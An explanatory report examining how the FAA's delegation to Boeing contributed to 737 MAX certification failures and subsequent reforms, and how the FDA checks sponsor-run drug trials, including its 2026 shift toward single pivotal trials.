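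That month FAA staff estimated that if MCAS were not corrected, the 737 MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing over 2,900 people. They assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false activation.

The number of crashes can be estimated by multiplying the number of false activations by the share of pilots who fail to respond. Fifteen crashes at a failure rate of 1 in 100 imply about 1,500 false activations, or roughly one for every three aircraft over their working lives. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, that is one activation in 288,000 flight hours, well within the limit for a major failure. MCAS could therefore have met the reliability target for its assigned class and still caused 15 crashes, even if 99 pilots in 100 handled it correctly.

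The method that forecast 15 crashes gives a much smaller risk over a few months, so the case for grounding the aircraft was less overwhelming than that total suggests. If 300 aircraft fly for five months while Boeing prepares new software, they do less than a thousandth of the flying that 4,800 aircraft would do in 30 years, and the chance of another crash is a little over 1%. The FAA had also warned pilots, and according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*, it accepted Boeing's proposed redesign before the second crash. It repeatedly said in public that it didn't have the data to justify a grounding.

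The weak point was the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail. Investigators knew of two flights with false activations, both on the same Lion Air aircraft. One crashed, and a third pilot helped save the other. Two flights are far too few to measure a failure rate, but they gave little support to a figure as low as 1 in 100. If half of all crews failed, the expected number of crashes in those five months would rise fiftyfold to about 0.65, giving a nearly even chance of at least one crash.

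Later reviewers criticised the method for this reason. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes a process that turns subjective judgements into very precise numbers. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* summarises a further inspector general's review, which found that the FAA lacked measurable data on human performance. The estimate also doesn't seem to have circulated widely inside the agency. In December 2019 the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told House investigators that he was unfamiliar with its details.

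Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. According to AVweb, the inspector general found that the agency had waited for more detailed data and had not overruled a recommendation from its staff.

### Whether delegation was to blame

The House committee's Democratic staff concluded that excessive delegation to Boeing had eroded the FAA's oversight. The Special Committee, however, found that the FAA had followed its process and made appropriate choices about which work to handle itself. It also warned that dismantling delegation could make flying less safe.

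The JATR panel wrote that with adequate oversight "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety", but found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that this process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The OIG also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough.

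These bodies had different tasks. The Special Committee reviewed a process and did not evaluate the aircraft or the assumptions behind it, so it could reach a favourable verdict even if the design was dangerous. The House committee's two senior Republicans on aviation drew a similar distinction in 2020, saying in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737* that the FAA had followed its process but that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate their assumptions. The Democratic staff's report is more accusatory, but it draws heavily on Boeing's emails and test records.

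Delegation probably did not cause the failure. If FAA employees had made every finding themselves with the same documents and rules, they probably would have missed the problem too. The hazard assessment was outdated, and the guidance gave pilots four seconds to react. FAA regulations also did not require anyone to test MCAS for combined mechanical and human failures.

In January 2019, after the first crash, the FAA carried out its first detailed review of MCAS, according to American Machinist. By then its staff knew that the system had played a part in the crash and that Boeing had not redone its failure assessments. The FAA still did not find that any of this broke its regulations, according to the House committee.

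The failure was due more to wrong assumptions shared by Boeing and the FAA than to delegation. Both expected pilots to recognise a false activation of the software as a runaway stabilizer and to deal with it quickly. If an FAA engineer had made the finding instead of a Boeing engineer, the assumed reaction time would still have been wrong, because it came from the FAA's own guidance.

These assumptions were harder to correct because apparently nobody responsible for approving MCAS put together what various people knew about the single sensor, the repeated activations, the slow test pilot, the larger stabilizer movements and the missing pages in the manual. Some of these communication gaps were inside Boeing and others were between FAA offices, so they could have arisen without delegation.

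Delegated judgement did harm mainly by limiting what the FAA learned. Authorized representatives were present when Boeing decided how to describe MCAS, and some knew about the simulator test or had doubts about the sensor. The House committee documented four cases where representatives failed to speak up for the FAA's interests, though it accepts that not all four violated FAA rules. An FAA engineer with the same knowledge could have challenged the four-second assumption without having an employer's schedule to protect.

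Such an engineer would still have needed support from FAA managers. In a separate dispute over the 737 MAX, FAA specialists objected that debris from an exploding engine could cut the cable that controls the rudder. FAA managers accepted the design against the advice of at least 18 agency staff, 13 of them technical experts.

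## What changed in aviation after the crashes, and with what result

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on December 27, 2020, nearly two years after the second crash. Congress kept delegation but added conditions, most of which address a specific failure on the 737 MAX. Elias describes them provision by provision.

### What Congress changed

The Act bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about how people will behave. This requirement was a response to the assumption that pilots would react to a false MCAS activation within four seconds, which a proper test might have shown to be wrong.

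Testing how pilots react helps only if the manufacturer cannot influence the test. Elias reports that Senate committee staff found in December 2020 that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times, and that at least one FAA pilot appeared to have been complicit. The FAA ran the tests as part of its work to return the 737 MAX to service.

Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how certain automated systems work and fail, which failures could be hazardous or catastrophic, and whether the aircraft has any bad handling characteristic that software has to correct. They must keep disclosing such information as they learn more. The FAA must check at several points in a project whether a system is new or unusual. These rules address Boeing's plan to present MCAS as part of an older system and its failure to tell the FAA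 about the test pilot who took more than 10 seconds to respond.

MCAS would clearly fall under the new duty because it was software that corrected the aircraft's handling. For some other systems, the duty depends on how severe the manufacturer thinks a failure would be, and Boeing underestimated the severity of MCAS failures. The maximum fine for withholding information is $1 million per violation, which is small next to the $200 million or more that simulator training could have cost Boeing on Southwest's orders alone.

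Since January 2022 the FAA has also had to approve or reject each person a company nominates to its ODA unit, normally within 30 days. This partly reverses the 2005 rule that let companies pick unit members themselves. The company still decides whom to nominate and still pays them, so the FAA has gained only a veto. A nominee may start work while the application is pending if the company has approved safeguards. If the FAA rejects the nominee, it must review all the work that person did on the agency's behalf.

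Another provision makes it illegal for supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with unit members. Many members at Boeing had reported undue pressure in the company's 2016 survey. Interference includes harassment, threats, and assigning members other duties that hinder their work for the FAA. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), by its Democratic staff, gives an example from the engine maker GE Aviation, where an engineer had to check engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing the same engines to pass.

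The FAA must assign its own experts to advise the ODA units of large aircraft and engine manufacturers, and neither the agency nor the company may forbid unit members to talk to them. This is meant to remove the layer of Boeing managers that had separated unit members from FAA experts.

The Act also deals with several narrower problems:

| What went wrong | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Boeing promised Southwest a discount if pilots needed simulator training | Manufacturers may not offer buyers financial incentives linked to the amount of pilot training |
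| Boeing had MCAS removed from the flight crew manual | Manuals must describe automated flight controls and explain what to do when they fail |
| Boeing did not redo its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign | Significant changes to an existing design need a safety assessment that uses realistic pilot reaction times |
| Boeing delivered aircraft with a cockpit alert that did not work | Manufacturers face a fine of up to $1 million for each aircraft they present for an airworthiness certificate that does not match its approved design |
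| Congress had pressed the FAA to delegate more and certify faster | The Act repeals the 2018 targets and bans bonuses for FAA staff who meet certification deadlines |

One reform requires the FAA to convene a team of government specialists for every application for a new airliner type certificate. The team identifies novel features and advises on the findings. The requirement would not have applied to the 737 MAX, because Boeing applied to amend an old certificate.

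### Slow progress on the repairs

The FAA was late with much of this. By the end of 2021 it had missed the deadline for reviewing whether it had enough technical staff, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Its Boeing office had 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees, about the same ratio as before the Act. The FAA did not issue its instructions on reporting interference until September 2022.

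The Act also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems within four years. These systems are company-wide procedures for finding and reducing hazards before they cause an accident. The FAA published its final rule in April 2024 and gave existing manufacturers until May 2027 to comply.

Boeing already had such a system because of its 2015 settlement with the FAA. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) reports that the FAA knew little about the system and had audited it once, in June 2021, finding no violations. But Boeing handled factory quality problems in a separate system that did not feed into this one, so the people looking for company-wide hazards lacked some of the best evidence.

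The Act required an expert panel to examine safety culture at companies with ODA units. The panel included people from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and manufacturers. It read 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, conducted seven surveys and held more than 250 interviews, according to AirInsight's *FAA Administrator's report on Boeing*. Its report, published in February 2024, described a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff on safety. Flying's *FAA Critical of Boeing Safety Culture* reports that employees also feared retaliation for raising concerns. The panel made more than 50 recommendations, and Boeing had six months to produce a plan for acting on them.

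Three years after Congress banned interference, many of Boeing's staff did not yet trust the ban to protect them. Surveys and interviews measure what employees believe, and some may have feared retaliation that would never have come. But the fear itself is a problem, because delegation depends on employees being willing to tell their employer no.

The FAA was slow to resolve complaints of undue pressure. The DOT Office of Inspector General reviewed 34 such allegations that Boeing had reported. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. After Boeing revised its procedures in June 2023, it notified the FAA of complaints within seven days, down from an average of almost six months. But it still left out details the FAA needed to judge whether Boeing had investigated properly.

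The evidence on disclosure is thinner. In December 2023 a bird struck an engine on a Southwest flight leaving New Orleans and set off a safety device that let so much smoke into the cockpit that the pilot could barely see beyond the first officer. A similar incident had happened before. According to an inspector general's report summarised in AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*, Boeing told the FAA in January 2024 that the incident did not meet its criteria for a safety issue, but changed its mind three days later. Boeing corrected itself quickly, unlike with MCAS, but the company still made the first judgement about severity.

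The Department of Transportation OIG still lists two of the 14 recommendations from its 2021 audit of the 737 MAX certification as open. Both concern weaknesses that helped MCAS get through certification. One is that the FAA update its rule on changed aircraft to deal properly with new technology in old designs. The other is that it improve procedures and record-keeping in the group that evaluates pilot training, whose officials had agreed to take MCAS out of the manual without knowing about the redesign.

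### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. Workers at its factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug to replace damaged rivets. A photograph taken after they closed it shows retaining bolts missing from three visible places.

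This was a production failure, and most of the new law on delegation concerns design, so the accident provides little evidence about whether the FAA now makes better findings on flight software. Delegation of the final check cannot explain the accident. Since November 2019, the FAA had itself issued the airworthiness certificate for every 737 MAX, so its own staff must have certified this aircraft. They probably could not have seen the missing bolts, because the cabin lining normally hides the plug by the time an aircraft is finished.

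The FAA grounded 171 aircraft and stopped Boeing from expanding 737 MAX production, according to the agency's records. A special audit recorded 23 cases in which Boeing employees had not followed procedures or lacked the necessary skill, according to a memo by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024).

Between fiscal years 2021 and 2023, the FAA audited Boeing's 737 and 787 production and suppliers more than 300 times, though its policy required only 54 audits. The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded in October 2024 that these audits were poorly targeted. Final assembly of the two aircraft involves more than 6,800 processes, and inspectors chose what to examine largely based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They seldom visited outside the weekday first shift. When they found nothing wrong, the FAA's database did not record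 which process they had examined, so the agency could not calculate how often each process failed.

FAA inspectors also accepted weak explanations. At least three times, they let Boeing attribute repeated violations at a supplier to what it called "institutionalized inertia". They then approved inspection changes that did not address the supplier's culture. The FAA agreed to all 16 of the inspector general's recommendations.

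### Returning the final check to Boeing

Boeing lost the right to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022, the second time because of poor production quality. In August 2023, FAA officials started the process of restoring that right. One official said the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved.

The DOT Office of Inspector General checked this against the FAA's data from more than 900 inspections. The average number of problems per finished 737 rose by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. More thorough inspectors could explain some of that rise, but the figures did not support a claim of improvement. For the 787, the FAA had data from only three inspections. The officials also did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure, and the agency could not produce any criteria for returning the task. The door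 plug accident happened before senior officials had approved the request.

Managers who favoured the change, however, reasonably said that they could not tell whether Boeing had relieved the pressure on its inspectors until those inspectors were doing the job again. The pressure was likely to be greatest at this stage because Boeing can't deliver an aircraft without the certificate. Under the old arrangement, Boeing could present an aircraft at any time, which might leave the inspector too little time before delivery. When the FAA took over the work, it required Boeing to schedule inspections.

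The FAA then took a more careful approach, alternating weeks with Boeing in issuing certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from September 29, 2025 (FAA, 2025). On July 17, 2026, the FAA reported that over eight months the findings on production quality had been "comparable" whoever issued the certificates, and it returned the whole task to Boeing from July 20. The FAA still inspects and audits production, and says its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of assembly, where they can find problems before other parts cover them.

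Alternating weeks made this a better test than the one in 2023. Boeing's and the FAA's inspectors checked aircraft from the same factories over the same period, so a general change in production quality would have affected both groups about equally. If Boeing's inspectors had routinely ignored defects to speed up deliveries, they would probably have reported fewer problems than the FAA's. The result is good evidence that they did not do so on a large scale during the trial.

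The comparison is weaker evidence about how the inspectors will behave later. Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the two sets of results and would give the task back to the company if they matched, so its managers had a strong reason not to interfere with the inspectors. The FAA's announcement also gives no figures, and "comparable" results could still differ considerably.

The trial may also be too small to show whether Boeing's inspectors miss rare defects that the FAA would catch. Suppose they checked 200 aircraft during the trial and would miss a serious defect of this kind on one aircraft in 500. The chance that the trial included even one such aircraft is only about one in three. The two groups' results would also match if neither could see a defect, such as missing bolts behind a cabin wall.

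The trial covered only the last check of individual aircraft, where two competent inspectors should usually agree about whether a part is missing or damaged. Design findings require judgements about questions like how pilots will react to an unfamiliar failure, and pressure or a shared mistake can affect those judgements without leaving a visible defect. The FAA had renewed Boeing's wider ODA for three years from June 2025, before the trial began.

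### What the crashes cost Boeing

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. Before returning to service, each aircraft needed new flight control software, rerouted wiring and a warning light for faulty angle-of-attack sensors, and pilots needed further training. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the crashes and grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion.

Later versions of the 737 MAX took much longer to certify than the first, which the FAA had approved five years after Boeing applied. The FAA approved the smallest, the MAX 7, in August 2026 after about a decade (Werner, 2026, *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification*). The largest, the MAX 10, followed in October and completed the family. Its approval also triggers new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Boeing has 1,555 orders for the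 MAX 10 and expects to deliver the first in 2027 (Airways, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 After Years of Delays*). The extra years were expensive for Boeing, but the length of the delay doesn't show how much of the time went into finding real problems. Neither version has been in service long enough for its safety record to show whether the longer process made it safer.

The criminal case had less effect. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The same day, it filed an agreement to defer prosecution for three years, in which Boeing accepted responsibility and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

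The door plug blew out two days before that period was due to end. A lawyer for the victims' families, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), argues that the accident exposed Boeing's failure to meet its safety obligations under the agreement. In May 2024 the Justice Department declared Boeing in breach, though on the narrower ground that it had failed to set up and enforce an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the plea deal that December, according to the case history in the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

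In May 2025 the two sides signed a different agreement, under which the government would drop the charge. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety improvements, and could choose its own compliance consultant. The government can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the agreement.

The judge dismissed the case in November 2025. Some of the families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit ruled on March 31, 2026, that prosecutors had not violated the families' rights and that it had no power to review the dismissal (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). In May, it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The charge against the company never went to trial. By September 2026, a $444.5 million fund for the estates of the 346 victims was about to begin making payments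 (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

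## How the FDA uses trials that companies run themselves

A drug company designs and pays for its own trials, recruits the doctors who run them and analyses the results. It wants a favourable result as much as Boeing wanted the 737 MAX certified, but none of its employees can make findings for the FDA. Before the main trials begin, FDA staff discuss with the company what result would show that the drug works. Afterwards, they check the data and decide whether the trials showed this.

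### From the laboratory to the decision

| Step | What the sponsor does | What the FDA does |
|---|---|---|
| Before human trials | Tests the drug in the laboratory and in animals, then applies to begin trials | Has 30 days to block the first trial |
| Phase 1 | Gives the drug to roughly 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, to study safety and dose | Can halt this or any later trial |
| Phase 2 | Looks for signs that the drug works in up to a few hundred patients | Meets the sponsor afterwards to discuss the main trials |
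| Phase 3 | Runs the main trials, with several hundred to several thousand patients | Comments on the plans and receives reports of serious side effects |
| Application | Submits the results, the data, manufacturing details and a proposed label | Has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review |
| Review | Answers questions | Reanalyses the data, inspects trial sites and factories, and approves or refuses |

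The first application covers the animal results, the manufacturing process and the plan for the first trial. If FDA staff think the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, they can stop it with a clinical hold. If they raise no objection within 30 days, it can go ahead. Under the 1938 Act a drug could also go on sale if the FDA didn't object in time, but the risk is lower here because a first trial involves only a few dozen people under close medical supervision.

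The FDA is trying to get drugs into human testing sooner. In *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), it wrote that some companies had been submitting more manufacturing data than a first trial requires, and that they could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only the required data. In September it launched a pilot programme for the same purpose that pairs drugmakers with research institutions (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

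The meeting at the end of phase 2 comes before the sponsor commits to pivotal trials, on which the approval decision mainly rests. The sponsor proposes which patients to enrol, what to compare the drug with, which outcome to measure and how to analyse it. FDA staff then say whether a good result would convince them. In its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the agency asks sponsors to discuss their approach no later than this meeting. A sponsor can also request written agreement on a trial's design. Neither step commits the FDA to approving the drug, because its staff judge the evidence only when they have the results.

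The FDA's review team includes physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists. To approve a drug, the FDA must find both that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. A drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit. If the FDA refuses approval, it sends the sponsor a letter listing the deficiencies, and the sponsor can run another trial and apply again.

### Making an interested party's evidence usable

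Many patients get better without treatment, and some feel better because they expect to. If a company gave its drug to 500 people and counted the recoveries, it would credit the drug with all of them. A control group, whose members get a placebo, another treatment or nothing, shows how many would have recovered anyway. The company could still make its drug look good by comparing it with a weak or outdated treatment, so the FDA has to examine the choice of comparison too.

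Some trials aim to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If the two perform equally well, either both worked or neither did. The FDA therefore considers this design credible where earlier trials found that the existing drug had a large and consistent effect.

Randomisation assigns patients to the drug or the control by chance, which stops doctors from steering healthier patients towards the drug, deliberately or not. Blinding hides from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment, so that their hopes can't influence the results. Blinding can fail if the drug has noticeable side effects. In one FDA example, a trial measures how far patients can walk in six minutes. Patients who have guessed that they are on the drug may try harder, and the trial may then no longer count as well controlled.

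The sponsor must also specify the main outcome and the method of analysis in advance in the trial's written plan, or protocol. Otherwise it could measure many outcomes and report whichever looked best. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, it has about a 40% chance of appearing to work on at least one of 20 unrelated outcomes. The protocol must also cover missing data. When patients leave a trial because the drug makes them ill, counting only those who stay makes the drug look better than it is.

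An outcome set in advance can still be the wrong one to measure. The FDA prefers to measure how patients feel, how well they function or how long they live. Sponsors often prefer a surrogate, such as a blood test result or tumour size, because it gives an answer sooner. If they use one, they need evidence that a change in it predicts a real benefit.

Before a trial can enrol anyone, an ethics board must approve it. American rules require the board to have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution. The board mainly protects participants from a sponsor that might take risks with them to get data faster or more cheaply, or mislead them about those risks. Doctors gave thalidomide to some 20,000 Americans without any such review. Ethics boards do less to prevent biased results, although they can reject a trial too badly designed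 to justify its risks.

Many large trials also have a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians, who see the results as they come in while the sponsor does not. The committee can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is causing harm or is already clearly effective. Without this arrangement, a sponsor could keep checking the results and stop when they happened to be favourable. Checking five times at even intervals would raise a useless drug's chance of appearing effective from 2.5% to about 7%. The sponsor usually appoints and pays the committee, which limits its independence.

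Companies might also hide trials that failed. A company that ran five trials of a useless drug would have a 12% chance of at least one favourable result, which would look impressive to anyone who did not know about the others. Federal law requires sponsors to list most trials after phase 1 in a public database, normally within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and generally to post the results within a year of completion. But *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026), a study of drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, found that the average time to posting exceeded the one-year limit. The FDA relies on the database less than doctors and patients do, because applicants must also report their trials directly to the agency.

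Sponsors must submit data on individual patients as well as averages. FDA statisticians use the data to repeat the main analysis, check which patients the sponsor left out and see whether the result holds under different assumptions about those who dropped out. This guards against selective analysis as well as honest mistakes. Joseph Ross, a professor at Yale School of Medicine, told RAPS, a society for specialists in medical regulation, that the FDA's reviews sometimes differ from what companies have published.

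Reanalysis is unlikely to expose a doctor who has invented plausible patients. FDA investigators therefore visit some trial sites and compare the submitted data with the original medical records. They can visit only a small share of sites, so they tend to choose those that enrolled many patients or reported unusual results.

For some drugs the FDA also convenes an advisory committee of outside experts, who hear from the company and FDA reviewers in public and usually vote. The vote isn't binding, but an open meeting makes it harder for a company to win approval through private pressure. It also lets outsiders challenge assumptions that the company and the regulator share, like the one Boeing and the FAA shared about how pilots would react. The FDA has recently avoided such meetings, according to *FDA Approval of New Drugs* (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2026), a critique from the consumer group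 Public Citizen.

The sponsor carries out many of these safeguards itself, including randomisation and blinding. They are credible mainly because the sponsor commits to them before it knows the results, and FDA staff can later compare what it did with what it promised. The next section is about measuring how well they work against commercial pressure.

### What the law counts as proof

The 1962 amendments require "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. This evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations that allow qualified experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will do what its label claims. FDA regulations specify details such as acceptable controls and methods of analysis. The effect must also matter to patients. The FDA may find a tiny improvement in a mild symptom insufficient, even if a very large trial detects it, but may accept an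 equally small improvement in survival.

The statute does not specify a number of trials, but AMR.Solutions (2026), a newsletter about antimicrobial drugs, traces the expectation of more than one to the plural word "investigations". The FDA interpreted the law as generally requiring two trials. In 1997 Congress added that one adequate and well-controlled trial could be enough if the FDA also had "confirmatory evidence", such as good results with the same drug in a closely related disease.

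The FDA has increasingly approved drugs on the basis of one pivotal trial. Earlier research summarised by Kaplan found that about 81% of approvals in the mid-1990s had two pivotal trials behind them, compared with about 53% in 2015–2017. Kaplan found that from 2017 onwards, new drugs were most often supported by a single study. Cancer and rare diseases account for many of these cases, because a second trial may be impractical or unethical. If a trial has shown that a drug greatly reduces deaths, doctors cannot easily justify giving half the patients in another trial a placebo.

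### What a second trial adds

Sponsors usually set the threshold for success so that a useless drug has a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of passing a trial. If a second trial is independent of the first, the drug's chance of passing both is 1/40 × 1/40, or 1 in 1,600.

The 1 in 40 refers to useless drugs that pass, which is different from the share of successful drugs that are useless. That share also depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work. Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works:

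| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |

A second trial is therefore most valuable when there was little reason to expect the drug to work. Besides taking time and money, requiring a second trial makes it more likely that an effective drug will be rejected. Such a drug would fail at least one of the two trials 19% of the time, compared with 10% if it had to pass only one.

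The figure of 1 in 1,600 assumes that only luck can make a useless drug pass. Suppose both trials share a flaw, such as side effects that reveal who is taking the drug, that gives a useless drug a 30% chance of passing each one. It would then pass both about 1 time in 11. For this reason, the FDA considers two trials with different designs potentially more persuasive than an exact repeat.

Testing a drug on more patients also makes side effects easier to find. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, a trial that gives it to 500 people has a 39% chance of including at least one case. Two such trials together have a 63% chance. The FDA warns in its draft that a trial may be large enough to prove effectiveness but too small or too short to establish safety.

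### One trial as the default

Late in 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, told the news outlet STAT that the agency would soon require only one pivotal trial for most products by default. RAPS reported that Makary argued one trial can have the same statistical power as two. According to STAT, the FDA's review divisions would be able to make exceptions case by case.

The statistical argument is sound if the single trial is large and has to meet a stricter threshold. A drug that works has an 81% chance of passing two trials that each have a 90% chance of detecting it. A single trial with the same total number of patients and a threshold of 1 in 1,600 would detect the drug about 91% of the time, and would pass useless drugs by luck no more often than the two trials would. But a sponsor that drops the second trial and keeps the usual threshold gives up most of the protection against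 luck.

Makary and Vinay Prasad, who then headed the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, set out the policy in February 2026 in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (Prasad and Makary, 2026). They accept the arithmetic but argue that it assumes companies are testing inert substances. Researchers now often know how a drug acts on the body and can measure intermediate effects, so the FDA has other grounds for believing a good result. They add that a second trial doesn't make up for a bad design. Critics had already faulted the agency for letting companies compare new drugs with treatments that Americans no longer used, and Prasad and Makary expect reviewers to catch more such problems if they have only one trial to examine.

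Prasad and Makary give cost as another reason, citing estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a single pivotal trial, which may also take years. They expect the savings to encourage drug development and perhaps weaken a common justification for high prices. The FDA could still require a second trial if, for example, it was unclear how a drug acted on the body or the first trial measured only a short-term or surrogate outcome.

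Their example of a drug that needed little proof is imatinib, a leukaemia treatment approved in 2001 for its effect on blood counts. Its benefit was large enough to show up later in national death rates. However, the FDA could already approve a drug like that after one trial. AJMC notes that the new default is more likely to affect drugs for common diseases. Those drugs often have smaller effects, which are harder to distinguish from luck or bias. A plausible mechanism is also a weaker guide, because many drugs that have one still fail in phase 3.

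Lega, Provencher and colleagues similarly criticize the policy, which they describe as a move from replication to coherence, in which the FDA asks whether the evidence fits together instead of whether someone can repeat the result. They argue that the statistical case for it neglects some factors that determine the risk of a false positive, including how plausible the drug's effect was before the trial. Lung researchers argue in *From Signal to Certainty* that a single trial should suffice only if it has a low risk of bias and finds a large, precisely measured benefit. They add that the European Medicines Agency puts more weight on replication. BioSpace reports in *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* an industry concern that even one large trial might not reveal all the benefits and risks of a drug for diabetes or high cholesterol, which millions of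 varied patients may take.

*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials objected more to how the agency had made the policy. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the reasoning acceptable and noted that over half of approvals already relied on one trial plus supporting evidence, but he thought a short article could not cover all the clarifications such a policy needs. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked whether Makary and Prasad had consulted anyone. Makary had told STAT that scientific staff supported the change. But Richard Pazdur left soon after becoming head of the FDA's drug centre, and said the policy and the way it became public were among his reasons.

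### From a journal article to draft guidance

The FDA published its draft guidance in June 2026, four months after the article. The guidance gives sponsors two ways to rely on one trial. They can combine an ordinary well-controlled trial with strong confirmatory evidence, usually from trials of the same drug in a related disease or of similar drugs. Or they can run a "highly persuasive" trial, which evidence from phases 1 and 2 may be enough to confirm. Such a trial should normally enrol a broad range of patients at several sites, lose track of very few of them and measure an outcome such as death or irreversible harm. Its secondary outcomes and its results in different groups of patients should also show effects in the same direction.

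The draft partly addresses the statistical criticism. The FDA acknowledges that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient for a single trial if there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work. But the draft doesn't set a stricter figure, so the protection will depend on what reviewers negotiate with each sponsor. The FDA also removed a passage from the 2019 version about one trial being the legal and scientific equivalent of two, as it explained in its notice announcing the draft. A sponsor with one trial must always supply confirmatory evidence, however good the trial is.

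The legal standard has not changed, and FDA guidance does not bind companies or the agency. It was less clear whether the original article stated FDA policy. *FDA's Departure from conventional policymaking procedures* (Oyster, Weinman and Bushman, 2026) lists the one-trial default among several policies that the agency announced in journals. In February, the senior Democrat on the House health subcommittee had written to the FDA to object to this practice. The agency replied in July that the announcements in question were not guidance and did not communicate its policy, according to *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (DeGette, 2026). The statement doesn't identify those announcements, so the one-trial article may or may not have been among them. Comments on the draft guidance closed on September 22, 2026, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

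Sponsors spend years on trials that they design around the FDA's advice, so an unexpected change in that advice can make their evidence useless. DeGette cites a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, for which the agency reversed its earlier position and demanded a new trial. The FDA has also been unusually lenient. In March 2026 it approved leucovorin, an old drug, for a rare brain condition based on published case reports and its own literature review, with no pivotal trial, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills. The newsletter said the decision eroded the agency's standards, while the FDA maintained that it had upheld them.

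The safeguards on company-run trials depend on FDA reviewers having the time and independence to use them. DeGette says the agency lost 3,500 jobs in early 2025 and accuses political appointees of making decisions that belong to scientists. She also saw signs of improvement after Makary's departure and said the FDA was hiring thousands of staff. Prasad had also left, and the acting commissioner who succeeded Makary in May is now leaving. On November 30, 2026, the health secretary named Sara Brenner as the next acting commissioner. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* that some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term.

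## How a company's interest distorts its evidence, and what catches it

Universities, hospitals and governments also run drug trials, sometimes on the same drugs as companies, so researchers can measure how far a sponsor's interest affects the results. They can also compare what a company published with what it had to give the FDA. Both methods show that company evidence favours the company's product. Much of this bias seems to arise after a trial ends, when somebody decides what to publish, and the FDA is well placed to catch that part.

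### Who paid for the trial

The most widely cited measurement comes from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded by others. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the company-funded ones would. Only four papers compared findings on harm, too few to show whether funding made a difference.

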